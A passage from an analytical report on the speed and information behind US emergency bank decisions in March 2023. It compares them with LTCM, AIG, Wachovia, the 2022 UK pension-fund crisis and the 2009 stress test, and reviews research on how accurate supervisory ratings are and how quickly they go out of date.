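| 6:15 p.m. | The agencies announce them, and the Federal Reserve announces its emergency lending programme |

On Monday both banks opened under FDIC control with all their deposits intact, and Treasury notified Congress.

The finding came about 54 hours after California closed the first bank, but the formal decision took less than four and a half of those hours. Yellen signed at most eleven minutes after the last recommendation reached Treasury. She could sign so quickly because the agencies had been exchanging drafts, the FDIC's lawyers had shown the papers to staff at Treasury and elsewhere before the board met, and she had been meeting her own staff all weekend. Both boards were unanimous. Everyone also had the same deadline of Monday morning, when the banks would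 either open or stay closed.

The Federal Reserve's Board voted two hours before bids were due, so it judged what would happen under the ordinary rule without knowing what a buyer would offer. Waiting for the bids would probably have made little difference. The FDIC received one valid bid and two invalid ones, and all three failed the least-cost test. It had also asked bidders to take only the insured deposits, so even a good bid would have left the uninsured depositors with a claim on whatever the FDIC could recover.

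### The six bases and the evidence for each

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve gave six bases for their recommendations, but these are closer to one chain of events than to six independent reasons. Depositors at other banks would panic and withdraw their money, so those banks would run short of cash and lend less. Companies that couldn't reach their deposits would fail to pay people, investors would lose confidence in similar banks, and the wider economy would suffer. If the forecast about depositors was wrong, most of the other reasons fail too.

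Officials relied mostly on fresh information from supervised banks to track deposit outflows. GAO reports that staff from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC obtained real-time figures that weekend on withdrawals, depositors' behaviour and liquidity from regional banks and the largest international ones. The FDIC recorded that on Friday several banks with large uninsured deposits were having difficulty paying customers. Staff also read press releases and earlier research on how runs spread, which they could have done without supervising any banks.

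The Friday withdrawals were unusually relevant evidence because they happened while uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank actually faced losses, so officials were seeing a small part of the ordinary rule's effects. In its memorandum, the Federal Reserve noted that the run had caused stress at banks with similar clients "despite material differences between the firms". An analyst who knew those differences well from the banks' balance sheets, and assumed that depositors knew them too, might have predicted too little contagion.

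Evidence of liquidity pressure came from the same channels. The FDIC's supervision division monitored banks it considered at higher risk more closely. Examiners contacted them frequently, asked how they were coping, and collected updated figures on securities, liquid assets and uninsured deposits. Information the supervisors already had helped them decide which banks were at higher risk and see what had changed. The Federal Reserve also gathered figures from its regional Reserve Banks on the discount window, its regular facility for short-term loans to banks. It has those figures because it makes the loans, whether or not it examines the borrower.

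The argument that credit would shrink was more of a forecast, because nobody could have measured a fall in lending over one weekend. Through supervisory monitoring during the crisis, officials found that certain banks had replaced lost deposits with wholesale funding, which comes from institutions and brokers rather than ordinary customers. Such funding usually costs more, so FDIC staff expected those banks to lend less. They based that prediction on experience of past liquidity crises.

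The most concrete evidence was of corporate disruption, and much of it came from companies and the press. By the end of the week, several of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had failed to make payroll. The harm had also spread beyond the bank's customers, because payroll companies that used the bank had paid late on behalf of clients that did not bank there. On Friday, some firms sold their uninsured claims at 90 cents on the dollar to get cash for wages. The FDIC learned from supervised banks that several of the depositors making significant withdrawals from other banks were also companies.

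At 90 cents on the dollar, a company with a $10 million claim gave up $1 million to get its money at once, which is a serious loss for a young firm. But buyers presumably expected to recover more than 90 cents, so the immediate danger may have been delay more than the final loss. If so, the advance that the FDIC had promised could have reduced that danger. Federal Reserve staff considered partial protection and thought it would help somewhat, but they expected that any material loss to uninsured depositors would still have significant adverse effects in financial markets. Their view is plausible given how depositors were already behaving, though it is again a judgement about how people would react.

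Officials judged the loss of market confidence mostly from public prices. An index of regional bank shares had its worst week since 2009. Investors were demanding a higher yield to lend to regional banks, and staff also followed the cost of insuring against large banks' default. FDIC staff thought banks with many uninsured depositors and large unrealised losses were especially likely to lose investors' confidence. Supervisors knew which banks fitted that description, but anyone could have identified them from the banks' public filings.

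The last basis, wider economic harm, had no separate evidence. Staff inferred it from the banks' funding, investors' confidence and the disruption to companies, and from economic theory and earlier experience. The Federal Reserve expected "materially weaker economic performance and materially higher unemployment", but GAO reports no estimate of the size of either effect.

Supervised banks supplied fresh information for four of the six bases, while the other two rested mainly on market data and inference. Officials got their strongest facts about other banks through supervision and their strongest facts about companies from the companies themselves.

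Some of the people who gave Treasury information stood to gain from a guarantee. Between Friday and Sunday, Treasury staff met asset managers and representatives of venture capital, the industry whose companies held much of the money at Silicon Valley Bank. Banks in a similar position also contacted Treasury. Despite their interest in the outcome, these people knew a lot about missed payrolls and frightened depositors. Treasury could compare their accounts with what the three bank regulators told it, including that runs were under way at other banks. Without supervisors, the government would have had fewer ways to check what it was told.

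### What ten-week-old balance sheets could show

Treasury staff used Call Reports dated 31 December 2022 to review the balance sheets and deposits of certain banks, including large regional ones. The reports were about ten weeks old, so staff couldn't use them to track the run, but the reports could help them judge which banks were exposed to one.

Call Reports contain the data needed to calculate two ratios for any large bank: the share of its deposits above the insurance limit, and its unrealised losses as a percentage of its capital. Staff could use these ratios to rank every large bank's vulnerability to a run in an afternoon, without calling anyone. In an invented example, Bank A's ratios are 90 percent and 80 percent, while Bank B's are 35 percent and 10 percent. Depositors at Bank A have more reason to leave, and if they do, the bank will have to sell securities at a loss it can barely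 afford.

Some of the figures were still fairly accurate on Thursday morning. Silicon Valley Bank had about $175 billion in deposits at the end of 2022 and about $166 billion when the run started, a fall of roughly 5 percent in ten weeks. Customers then tried to withdraw 85 percent of their deposits in two days, so the year-end total was badly out of date by Friday.

Other figures were further off. Signature had reported that 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, while the FDIC later put the share at failure at 67 percent. Friday's run can't explain most of that gap. On the year-end numbers, even if every dollar that customers requested was uninsured, the share would only have dropped to about 87 percent:

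(79.5 − 18.6) ÷ (88.6 − 18.6) ≈ 0.87

Signature would have looked vulnerable on either figure, so the discrepancy matters little for identifying vulnerable banks, but much more for estimating how much money depositors might withdraw.

Treasury staff also couldn't tell from Call Reports how much a bank could borrow by Monday. To borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, a bank must pledge acceptable collateral, and the paperwork takes time. Silicon Valley Bank had not tested its ability to borrow there in 2022 and didn't have the right collateral arrangements. The Federal Reserve concluded that better arrangements probably wouldn't have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. Unlike withdrawals, these arrangements change slowly, so supervisors could record them months ahead and check them with a small test loan.

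In March 2023 officials had to fill gaps in their information by calling people. The calls also gave them hourly withdrawal figures, but without the balance sheets they would have had trouble telling whether a bank's withdrawals were large enough to endanger it.

### Stress tests and plans for failure

Silicon Valley Bank had apparently not yet faced a supervisory stress test. Its parent had only recently grown past $100 billion in assets, and the rules gave it long transition periods. The Federal Reserve says in its review that without the rule changes of 2018 and 2019, the parent would have been subject to supervisory stress testing "at an earlier date", but this does not establish exactly when its first test was due.

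The group ran its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would have enough cash if depositors left. It failed them repeatedly after stricter standards took effect in July 2022. Management planned to increase the group's borrowing capacity but had not finished by March, and it also switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests. The Federal Reserve therefore had a warning about this bank, but by the time anyone was considering a systemic finding, the bank had already failed to withstand actual withdrawals.

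As GAO describes them, none of the six bases includes a stress-test result. The closest thing in the official accounts is a set of scenario analyses that Federal Reserve staff ran for the emergency lending programme, not for the finding. The staff examined whether the central bank would lose money on its loans if many borrowers defaulted, and concluded that with Treasury's backing it would not, even in an extremely severe scenario.

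Officials may still have looked at stress-test files for the larger banks that weekend without GAO mentioning it. But solvency tests would have helped little, because the immediate question was whether depositors would leave. According to a review by the FDIC's inspector general (FDIC OIG, 2023), Signature counted as well capitalized under the rules that require regulators to act when capital falls. An official who looked only at capital would have had no reason to worry about the bank.

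Resolution plans were the documents best suited to the legal test, but the FDIC had one only for Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had submitted its first plan in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it, which normally takes five or six months. FDIC staff told GAO that, in their preliminary view, the plan was not thorough. It named no potential buyers for the whole bank and gave no detail on how much cash the bank would need in a crisis. Signature's first plan was not due until June 2023.

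### Signature's changing figures

Calling a bank helps only if the bank can give a usable answer. The best evidence on this comes from the two agencies that supervised Signature. The FDIC published a review of its own supervision (FDIC, 2023), and the head of New York's Department of Financial Services described the weekend in testimony to the Senate (Harris, 2023). Both agencies were defending themselves as well as explaining what happened, and had reason to stress the bank's faults, but their accounts agree on the main points.

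Signature had trouble working out which of its securities it had already pledged. A bank that has promised a bond to one lender can't use the same bond to borrow from another, so only unpledged securities count as available liquidity. In February 2023, examiners questioned Signature's figures, and the bank had to refile its year-end Call Report with a correction of several billion dollars. It kept understating its pledged securities, and so overstating its liquidity, until the day it failed.

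On Saturday afternoon the regulators told Signature's executives and directors that they needed accurate and complete information. The bank wouldn't commit to a time, so the regulators set a deadline of 4 p.m. The first figures arrived at 4:44 and were incomplete. Executives had been insisting that the bank had $5 billion in unpledged securities available for Monday, but at ten that night they cut the figure to $900 million without explanation.

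Estimates of withdrawals also changed. At noon on Saturday, Signature thought it had about $3 billion in outstanding requests. By the evening its estimate had fallen to between $1.6 billion and $2.3 billion, while Harris's department, using information from the bank, estimated that $4.6 billion in requests was left over from Friday. By Sunday evening the estimates were between $7.4 billion and $7.9 billion. New requests explain some of the increase, but the fall in Signature's estimate on Saturday shows that the bank didn't know its own position.

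Signature produced its first comprehensive liquidity plan at noon on Sunday and had sent four different versions by 3:09 p.m. In a disclaimer on the last three, it told the regulators not to "definitively rely" on them. The plans counted assets that could not produce cash by Monday. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York needed weeks to assess Signature's commercial property loans, and Signature already knew that the New York Fed would not accept $18 billion of another type of loan because foreign investors were involved.

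Signature's most revealing error was about incoming deposits. The bank said it expected $6 billion, including $5 billion from a virtual currency company that was moving money out of Silicon Valley Bank. New York's regulators also supervised that company, so they could check with it directly. The company told them it would deposit about half what Signature had claimed from it, and not before Tuesday.

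Together, the claims about securities and new deposits came to $11 billion, more than enough to cover the $7.9 billion of known withdrawals. Had regulators accepted both, they might have let Signature open on Monday. They rejected the figures because examiners had caught the pledging errors before, the New York Fed knew what collateral it would take, and regulators could check with another firm they supervised. This is the best evidence from the weekend that supervision gives officials grounds for disbelieving a bank, in addition to data.

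Even so, the two agencies reached different figures. FDIC staff calculated that Signature had $3 billion available in the best case, while New York's regulators put its certain liquidity at $4.27 billion. Officials can decide on poor data when every plausible value leads to the same answer, and here both figures did. Known withdrawals exceeded the higher one by at least $3 billion, before counting the further run of about $11 billion that New York's regulators thought the bank had to be ready for on Monday.

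Officials may not always be so lucky. Banks other than Signature supplied most of the evidence that the run was spreading, and GAO does not report how accurate their figures were that weekend. Signature's figures were probably less accurate than most, since examiners had criticised its liquidity planning for years. But the other banks were also under pressure, and the agencies had no time to audit their figures.

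### Was the finding right?

The figures from after 12 March fit the view that the finding helped, but they don't prove it. Deposit outflows from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the week after the failures and stabilized the week after that. Regional bank shares steadied after 13 March. But the cost of insuring against default at similar regional banks kept rising until the end of the month.

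GAO cautioned that nobody can know how these indicators would have moved without the intervention, or separate its effect from that of the lending programme. Some measures suggest that the financial system was under less strain than the headlines implied. Expected stock market volatility rose less than it had several times in 2022, and a broad index of financial conditions stayed looser than its average since 1971. This may be because the government acted so quickly, or because the danger was smaller than officials feared. The weekend therefore shows that officials can make a finding quickly, but it is much less certain that their finding was correct.

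### How much of the speed came from supervision

Supervision did little to help detect the trouble. Silicon Valley Bank announced its own losses, its publicly traded shares crashed, and its customers spread the alarm through texts and social media. The Federal Reserve found Signature's overdraft through its work moving money between banks, which is separate from bank examination.

Continuous supervision helped officials most in collecting information. Within two days, they learned which other banks were struggling to pay, who was withdrawing money, and what those banks had left. This fits one part of the explanation, that years of supervision had built working channels of communication with the banks.

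Officials relied only partly on supervision to interpret events. Examiners' experience was valuable in judging Signature's claims, and supervisors could compare banks across the system. But Treasury's understanding of the vulnerable banks came from public filings, and officials based their forecasts of less lending and a weaker economy on general knowledge of crises. The record contains no evidence that stress tests had prepared officials to make the finding, and the plans for winding up the two banks were almost no help.

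The decision was quick because the boards agreed, the law set no numerical threshold, and officials faced a Monday morning deadline. A government with no examiners would still have had public balance sheets, share prices, reports of missed payrolls, and the central bank's records of loans and payments. Because the legal test was so loose, this information might have been enough to reach the same finding on the same Sunday. But officials would have known far less about which other banks were in trouble, and they might have believed Signature's figure of $11 billion.

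## Can officials decide quickly when they lack information in advance?

Officials can decide quickly with very little advance information. In 1998, 2008 and 2022, American and British officials took emergency action within five days over firms or funds they didn't supervise and whose finances they barely knew. But they relied heavily on what the firms told them, and in the most expensive case they had to rework the rescue several times. When US officials wanted precise answers about 19 large banks in 2009, they took about ten weeks, even though most of those banks already had examiners.

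### Long-Term Capital Management, September 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund open only to wealthy investors. It looked for similar bonds whose prices had drifted apart and bet that the gap would close, mostly with borrowed money. At the end of 1997 it held about $28 of assets for every $1 of its own capital. At that ratio, a small fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the capital:

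1 ÷ 28 ≈ 3.6 percent

On 17 August 1998, Russia effectively devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors everywhere rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps widened instead of closing. The fund lost 44 percent of its capital that month.

The Federal Reserve had no authority over the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. The New York Fed learned of the trouble in early September from banks and from the fund's partners, who called to say they were raising new capital. By Friday 18 September the partners had failed to raise it, and they invited officials to a briefing. A team from the New York Fed and the Treasury went to the fund's offices in Connecticut that Sunday. According to GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000), the team heard an oral presentation and did no independent analysis of it. They did not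 see the fund's books.

The team learned the outlines of the fund's positions, which were much larger than other traders had imagined, and the names of the firms most exposed to it. McDonough (1998), then president of the New York Fed, told Congress that if the fund defaulted, more than 75 firms would rush to close out their trades with it at the same time. Prices would move violently, investors who had never dealt with the fund would lose money too, and some markets might stop functioning for days.

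Direct losses to the fund's creditors worried McDonough less. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) put these at $3 billion to $5 billion for the 17 most exposed firms. Regulators thought the major creditors could survive losses of that size. McDonough said he might well have judged differently if markets had not just been through the shock of August. So his judgement depended partly on a Sunday briefing and partly on market conditions, which his staff followed every day.

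On Monday the New York Fed contacted three of the largest creditors. The fund lost another $500 million that day, according to the chronology in GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management*. By Wednesday evening, 14 banks and securities firms had agreed to put in about $3.6 billion and take control of the fund. They had recovered all of that money by December 1999.

This took three days from the briefing, but the Federal Reserve made no formal finding and spent no public money. It brought creditors together, and they sent their own teams to the fund on Tuesday to examine its positions. The creditors, who had money at stake, did much of the checking that officials had not done. If McDonough had been wrong, the immediate harm would have been small. The longer-term harm is harder to judge, because some people in the industry feared that large firms would now take more risks, expecting the Federal Reserve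 to step in again.

The government also had more information than the Sunday visit suggests. In March 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission received the fund's 1997 accounts, which showed the 28-to-1 ratio and derivatives contracts with a face value of more than $1 trillion. The commission received more than 1,000 such statements a year, checked them for compliance with its rules, and found nothing wrong with this one. The Federal Reserve had recently surveyed banks about their dealings with hedge funds and had also found no problem. In August the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) heard that the fund was in difficulty, but the fund dealt mostly with securities firms' affiliates that the SEC did not regulate.

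The agencies already had information about the fund, but none thought its piece important enough to share. GAO doubted that sharing would have been enough to reveal the danger, because regulators measured each firm's exposure after subtracting collateral, which made the fund look harmless. The fund's borrowing ratio would not have stood out either, since Goldman Sachs's was 34-to-1 and Merrill Lynch's was 30-to-1.

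### AIG, September 2008

American International Group (AIG) was a huge insurer that had made two bad bets on American mortgages. One of its units had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on bonds, covering securities built from mortgages. Its life insurers had also lent out securities for cash and invested much of that cash in mortgage bonds. As mortgages went bad in 2007 and 2008, both the swap buyers and the borrowers of the securities could demand cash from AIG.

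The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the whole AIG group because AIG owned a small savings bank, and state regulators oversaw its American insurers. In the autumn of 2007, a state regulator found growing losses in AIG's securities lending and privately told the federal office. The federal office was worried about how AIG valued the securities behind its swaps, but according to the state regulator, it did not tell the states. GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011) found no sign that any of these supervisors told the Federal Reserve about AIG's problems before the summer of 2008.

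The New York Fed had been following AIG through public information. Its staff wrote a memorandum about the swaps in February 2008 and wanted a meeting with the Office of Thrift Supervision in May, but it didn't happen until 11 August. On 2 September another memorandum called AIG's cash position precarious. Officials knew that the company was in trouble but not how much money it needed.

The New York Fed's president says the Federal Reserve first received non-public information about AIG on Friday 12 September 2008. Estimates that day of how much money the company needed ranged from $20 billion to $40 billion. By Sunday they ranged from $35 billion to $124 billion. The top figure was a worst case in which several kinds of funding all came due that week. On Monday the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. On Tuesday, four days after receiving that first information, the Federal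 Reserve's Board approved a loan to AIG of up to $85 billion.

In those four days, New York Fed staff built a profile of AIG's risks, read public information on its insurance subsidiaries, and obtained from the company a list of the institutions most exposed to it. They didn't have time to consult the Office of Thrift Supervision about AIG's condition. The Board never received a final written staff recommendation on whether to lend. GAO found only one quantitative analysis of the danger that AIG posed to the financial system. Staff had done it before Lehman's bankruptcy, using AIG's past share returns, and concluded that the company was not systemically important. Officials said the bankruptcy changed their view of what a second failure would do.

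Officials also feared that if AIG's parent company went bankrupt, state regulators would seize its insurers and make an orderly wind-up impossible. One former state official warned them that this was highly likely. But several state insurance officials later told GAO that the parent's bankruptcy would not have obliged them to act as long as the insurers were solvent. The risk of seizure was central to the forecast, and a supervisor that knew the whole group could have examined it months earlier.

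The government kept revising its aid to AIG after the first loan. In October the Federal Reserve agreed to provide up to $37.8 billion more against AIG's securities. In November the government replaced part of the original loan with $40 billion of share purchases and announced two new vehicles to buy AIG's troubled assets or the securities it had insured. It restructured the aid again in March 2009. The total reached $182.3 billion, more than twice the original commitment.

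The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) criticised how broadly the money was spread, because AIG's trading partners were paid in full whether they were pension funds or sophisticated investors who had knowingly taken a risk. The panel rejected officials' claim that their only choices were to let AIG fail or rescue it entirely. It argued that officials could have started work on a private rescue earlier, combined public and private money, or demanded discounts from the creditors, though it conceded that a private rescue might have been impossible.

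Better information would have addressed only part of this criticism. Officials might have started earlier if they had known in August how large the shortfall was. But Timothy Geithner, who had led the New York Fed at the time, told the panel that it would have been wrong for a central banker to press private firms into the deal, and that paying creditors in full was necessary to stop a panic. Those were policy judgements, and he might have held to them even with perfect data. The panel had also feared that taxpayers would lose money, but in the end they did not. The Treasury said in December 2012 that the government had recovered $22.7 billion more than it had committed.

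### Wachovia, two weeks later

Wachovia, the fourth-largest banking organisation in the United States, is a useful comparison because the OCC supervised its main bank. On 29 September 2008, officials made their first systemic risk determination, and it concerned Wachovia.

The agencies' case for Wachovia was more specific than their case for AIG. The FDIC analysed Wachovia's cash with the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, and projected withdrawals from its deposits and brokerage accounts. The Federal Reserve listed the financial firms most exposed to the bank, notably mutual funds, and noted the bank's large role in payment systems. Officials had also just seen the lender Washington Mutual fail under the ordinary rule, with heavy losses for its bondholders. They estimated that applying the ordinary rule to Wachovia would cost the insurance fund nothing, so the argument for an exception rested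 entirely on harm to others.

Even so, GAO reports that such discussions generally took "a few days", so officials do not seem to have decided faster about Wachovia than about AIG. Citigroup agreed to buy Wachovia's banking operations and absorb the first $42 billion of losses on $312 billion of loans, with the FDIC covering any further losses. But a few days later, Wachovia announced a merger with Wells Fargo that needed no FDIC help, and the guarantee never took effect.

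Officials with detailed knowledge of Wachovia, a supervised bank, couldn't foresee that a buyer would soon take it without help. This doesn't prove that the determination was a mistake, because Wells Fargo had also asked for FDIC support when it bid on 28 September, and the announcement of the Citigroup deal may have kept Wachovia open long enough for a better offer to arrive.

On 14 October the Treasury made a second determination, which allowed the FDIC to guarantee new debt and certain uninsured deposits across the banking industry. One of the FDIC's reasons was the danger of large withdrawals of uninsured deposits. Its officials later told GAO that they had not been tracking those withdrawals and had relied on anecdotal reports from banks and their main supervisors. The government made its broadest finding without a figure for these withdrawals, even though every bank in the country had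 an examiner of some kind.

A government can also act quickly without first completing a formal finding. Officials announced help for Citigroup on 23 November 2008, but the Treasury didn't sign the determination until 15 January 2009, 53 days later. On two other occasions, the agencies announced emergency measures and the Treasury had still not signed a determination when GAO reported in 2010. GAO objected that an announcement can move markets almost as much as a determination while avoiding the duty to document the reasons. Others then lack a record they could use to check the government's reasoning.

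### British pension funds, September 2022

Many British pension schemes promise retirees a fixed income for decades. When interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to keep those promises. Liability-driven investment (LDI) protects against this risk by holding assets that gain value when rates fall, mainly long-dated gilts (British government bonds). Schemes often held gilts through funds that borrowed money to buy more of them.

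A bond's duration measures how sensitive its price is to interest rates, so the loss when yields rise is roughly:

*loss* ≈ *duration* × *rise in yield* × *value of bonds*

Suppose a fund holds £100 million of gilts with a duration of 20, bought with £33 million of its own money and £67 million of borrowed money. If yields rise by one percentage point, the gilts lose about £20 million and the fund's own £33 million shrinks to about £13 million. Its lenders demand more collateral. If it can't get cash from its pension schemes in time, it has to sell gilts, and the sales push yields up further.

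On Friday 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in three trading days. On Tuesday evening, fund managers told the Bank of England that several liability-driven investment (LDI) funds were likely to owe more than they owned and would have to start winding up the next morning. In a letter to Parliament on 5 October, the Bank's deputy governor Jon Cunliffe said that at least £50 billion of gilts might have come up for forced sale in a short time, in a market that usually traded about £12 billion a day.

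The Bank announced its intervention on Wednesday 28 September, five days after the tax announcement and less than a day after the Tuesday warning. It said it would buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day for 13 working days. Yields on 30-year gilts fell by more than a percentage point that day.

The Bank didn't supervise these funds. One British regulator oversaw the pension schemes and another oversaw the asset managers, while many of the funds were legally based in Ireland or Luxembourg. The Bank had understood the general danger for years, and its financial stability committee had looked at pension funds' borrowing and derivatives in 2018. But British regulators lacked regular, complete data on how much each fund had borrowed and how far yields could rise before it ran out of collateral. Officials had to get much of this data from the managers during the crisis.

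The measure's design partly made up for this ignorance. The Bank offered to buy for a short period and could refuse prices it didn't like, so it did not need to know exactly how many gilts the funds would sell. It could also adjust the offer as it learned more, and it raised the daily limit to £10 billion on 10 October and added inflation-linked gilts the next day. It bought £19.3 billion in total, far below the £65 billion that the original limits would have allowed, and had sold everything by mid-January 2023.

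### The 2009 stress test

Officials took much longer when they wanted to know how much capital each large bank needed. On 10 February 2009 the US Treasury announced a common test for all 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets. The bank regulators began it on 25 February and published the results 71 days later, on 7 May. More than 150 supervisors, examiners, analysts and economists took part.

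The work had several stages:

1. Regulators wrote two economic scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one of them worse than most forecasters expected, with unemployment above 10 percent in 2010.
2. Each bank projected its losses and income under both, starting from its position at the end of 2008, and sent regulators detailed data on its loans and securities.
3. Teams of specialists compared the projections across banks, asked for more data, and replaced estimates they found too optimistic.
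4. Regulators combined the results and calculated how much capital each bank would need to get through the worse scenario.

Officials estimated that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion in the worse scenario, and that ten of them needed more capital. Based on figures from the end of 2008, those ten needed $185 billion. But since then the banks had sold assets, restructured their capital and earned more than expected, which reduced the need by about $110 billion, to $75 billion. Bank of America accounted for $33.9 billion of that. If officials had relied on the year-end figures alone, they would have demanded more than twice as much capital.

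Most of the 19 banks already had examiners, but four (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, American Express and GMAC) had become bank holding companies only in the last months of 2008. Resident examiners also had not been collecting the same data in the same format at every bank. The Federal Reserve began yearly reviews of large banks' capital in 2011 and built the regular data collection it still uses, so that a later test could start with much of the information already collected.

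The test took longer than the emergency decisions partly because officials had a harder question to answer. For the October 2008 determination, they only had to judge that the banking system was in danger, but in 2009 they had to give 19 companies separate figures that investors would believe.

| Case | Time to decision | Information held beforehand | Information gathered in the crisis | Later corrections |
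|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM, 1998 | 3 days from the briefing | Accounts and surveys at several agencies, unshared | Oral briefing, then creditors' own inspection | None to the rescue, and creditors recovered their investment |
| AIG, 2008 | 4 days from the first non-public information | Public data at the New York Fed, supervisors' findings elsewhere | AIG's estimates and its list of exposed firms | Reworked repeatedly, and total aid more than doubled |
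| Wachovia, 2008 | A few days | Bank supervisors' knowledge | Projected withdrawals, exposed firms, two bids | Guarantee unused after a better offer |
| LDI funds, 2022 | 5 days from the tax announcement | General understanding of the risk, patchy data on funds | Managers' warnings and estimates | Daily limit doubled, inflation-linked gilts added |
| Stress test, 2009 | 71 days from launch | Examiners at most banks, data in differing formats | Projections and loan data from all 19 | Tests and data collection made regular |

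### Does speed need advance information at all?

Step 5 of the argument for supervising first was that fast findings in banking depend on continuous supervision. These cases show that this is false if "depend" means that officials can't act fast without such supervision. Officials acted within days on a hedge fund they had no power over, an insurer that other agencies supervised, and pension investments that no single regulator fully oversaw. They took about as long to act on Wachovia, even though they had much more information about it.

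It may be that information mainly determines how accurate and well targeted a decision is. A simple calculation shows why officials can act on so little. Let *p* be the probability that an emergency measure prevents the feared harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of the measure, including any encouragement to take risks later. Acting is worthwhile, on average, if:

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

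Suppose the harm would be $500 billion and the measure to prevent it costs $20 billion. Officials should act if the probability of the harm is above 4 percent. If they know only that it is between 10 and 60 percent, they know enough to act. If the measure costs $200 billion, the threshold rises to 40 percent, and better information could change the decision because the threshold is now inside their range. Officials therefore need little evidence to justify a cheap measure against a possible catastrophe, but much more to justify an expensive one. By this standard, the New York Fed's decision in 1998 was easy, and the AIG decision was much harder.

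The link between information and accuracy is also weaker than this account suggests. The Wachovia decision was the best informed of the emergency decisions, but nobody used the guarantee it produced. The LTCM decision was based on an unchecked briefing and needed no correction. Luck and the choice of measure also mattered.

These few cases can disprove the claim that officials always need information in advance to decide quickly, but they can't show how much time it usually saves, because no two cases differ only in what officials knew. The table also includes only cases in which the government acted, so it would leave out any in which ignorance led officials to miss a danger or hesitate until it was too late. Only Wachovia's case went through the legal test for a systemic risk determination. The others used a central bank's ordinary influence, its emergency lending power or its ability to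 buy bonds.

Supporters of advance supervision can reply that these decisions look fast because the count starts late. The Federal Reserve decided on AIG four days after receiving non-public information, but 347 days after a state regulator had met AIG's managers about growing losses, so most of the time went on noticing the problem. By September most of the alternatives had gone, and would-be investors told GAO that a weekend was too short for a deal that would usually take at least four weeks. GAO suggested that officials could ease the pressure by compiling information in advance and seeking private solutions sooner.

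Officials were also better informed than they appear. The New York Fed didn't know LTCM, but it supervised three of the banks in the eventual rescue and dealt regularly with nearly all the other firms. Its familiarity with these firms partly made up for not knowing the fund, because it could bring them together within two days.

The best reply is that the people who gave officials information during these crises wanted a rescue, or at least stood to gain from one, so they had a motive to explain how bad things were. LTCM's partners invited officials to Connecticut, AIG's chief executive had been asking about government help since July, and the LDI managers called the Bank of England themselves. A company that expects an emergency finding to shut down its work has the opposite motive. Signature Bank had a similar motive in 2023, and regulators doubted its optimistic figures partly because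 they had examined it before. The emergency powers that American lawmakers are drafting for AI would mostly stop or restrict companies, so officials using them should expect answers more like Signature's than AIG's.

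## How reliable is supervisory knowledge, and how quickly does it go out of date?

Supervisors' confidential knowledge is useful, but much of it goes out of date within months. Research on American banks in the 1980s and 1990s found that examiners' ratings contained information missing from public figures. But once ratings were more than about six months old, a simple calculation from public balance sheets predicted bank failures better. At the two banks that failed in March 2023, supervisors had recorded serious weaknesses years earlier but had not made either bank fix them.

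Regulators' distrust of Signature's $11 billion figure suggests that earlier supervision can improve a crisis decision, but one case can't show how often supervisors' knowledge is that good. Every full examination ends in a dated CAMELS rating (CAMEL before 1997, when supervisors added the last component), so researchers can compare thousands of ratings with what happened next. These studies may understate what examiners know, because a rating is a crude summary of a long report.

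### What confidential information adds

If examiners learn things that nobody else knows, their ratings should improve forecasts by people who haven't seen them. Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1999), in *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?*, tested this on forecasts of unemployment and inflation up to four quarters ahead. They checked whether the errors in forecasts by three commercial forecasters and the Federal Reserve's staff were related to the share of bank assets held by banks with the worst rating, 5.

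The errors were clearly related to that share. When it was one percentage point higher, unemployment four quarters ahead was more than a quarter of a point above the forecast, and inflation was 1.33 points below it. The researchers then added public figures on banks' capital, bad loans, earnings and liquidity. The unemployment result held at every horizon, so the useful information in the ratings was apparently confidential. The inflation result was statistically significant only for the longest forecasts.

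The Federal Reserve held the ratings, but most of the staff who wrote its forecasts had no access to them, so they made the same errors as the commercial forecasters. The governors and regional Reserve Bank presidents did have access, and they seem to have used the ratings when they voted on interest rates. As the share of assets in 5-rated banks rose from 0.3 to 1.9 percent, the estimated probability that a member would vote to tighten policy fell from nearly 40 percent to under 10 percent.

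Peek and colleagues also found signs that supervisors had been reluctant to give the largest banks a 5. Among the 50 largest banks, a rating of 4 helped predict inflation, as a 5 did at other banks. The evidence is only suggestive, but if supervisors were reluctant, an official who received the ratings without knowing the examiners' habits would have underestimated the trouble at the largest banks.

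*Does the Federal Reserve Possess An Exploitable Informational Advantage?* (Peek, Rosengren and Tootell, 1999) traced the advantage from confidential ratings to banks without publicly traded shares. Ratings of traded banks added little, presumably because shareholders and disclosure rules had already forced those banks to reveal bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's parent and Signature were both publicly traded, so on this evidence their ratings should have added little to what investors could find out.

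The measure would also have missed both banks. On the morning of 10 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's overall rating was 3 and Signature's was 2, so neither bank's assets would have counted towards the share in 5-rated banks. Officials who wanted evidence for their forecast of wider economic harm would have found no warning in the measure about the two banks that prompted the forecast.

Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, found that supervisors' assessments of large bank holding companies were generally less accurate than share or bond market indicators in predicting changes in performance, except when supervisors had recently inspected the bank. Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other. The study covers 1989 to 1992. Berger and colleagues suggest that the results may partly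 reflect different incentives, since supervisors and investors want to know different things about a bank.

More recent evidence is more favorable to supervisors. Gaul and Jones (2021), in a working paper for the OCC, examined ratings from 1984 to 2020 and found that both the overall rating and the management score helped predict banks' later performance and risk. The finding about the management score supports critics of the new CAMELS revision who want regulators to keep paying attention to management.

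### How fast a rating ages

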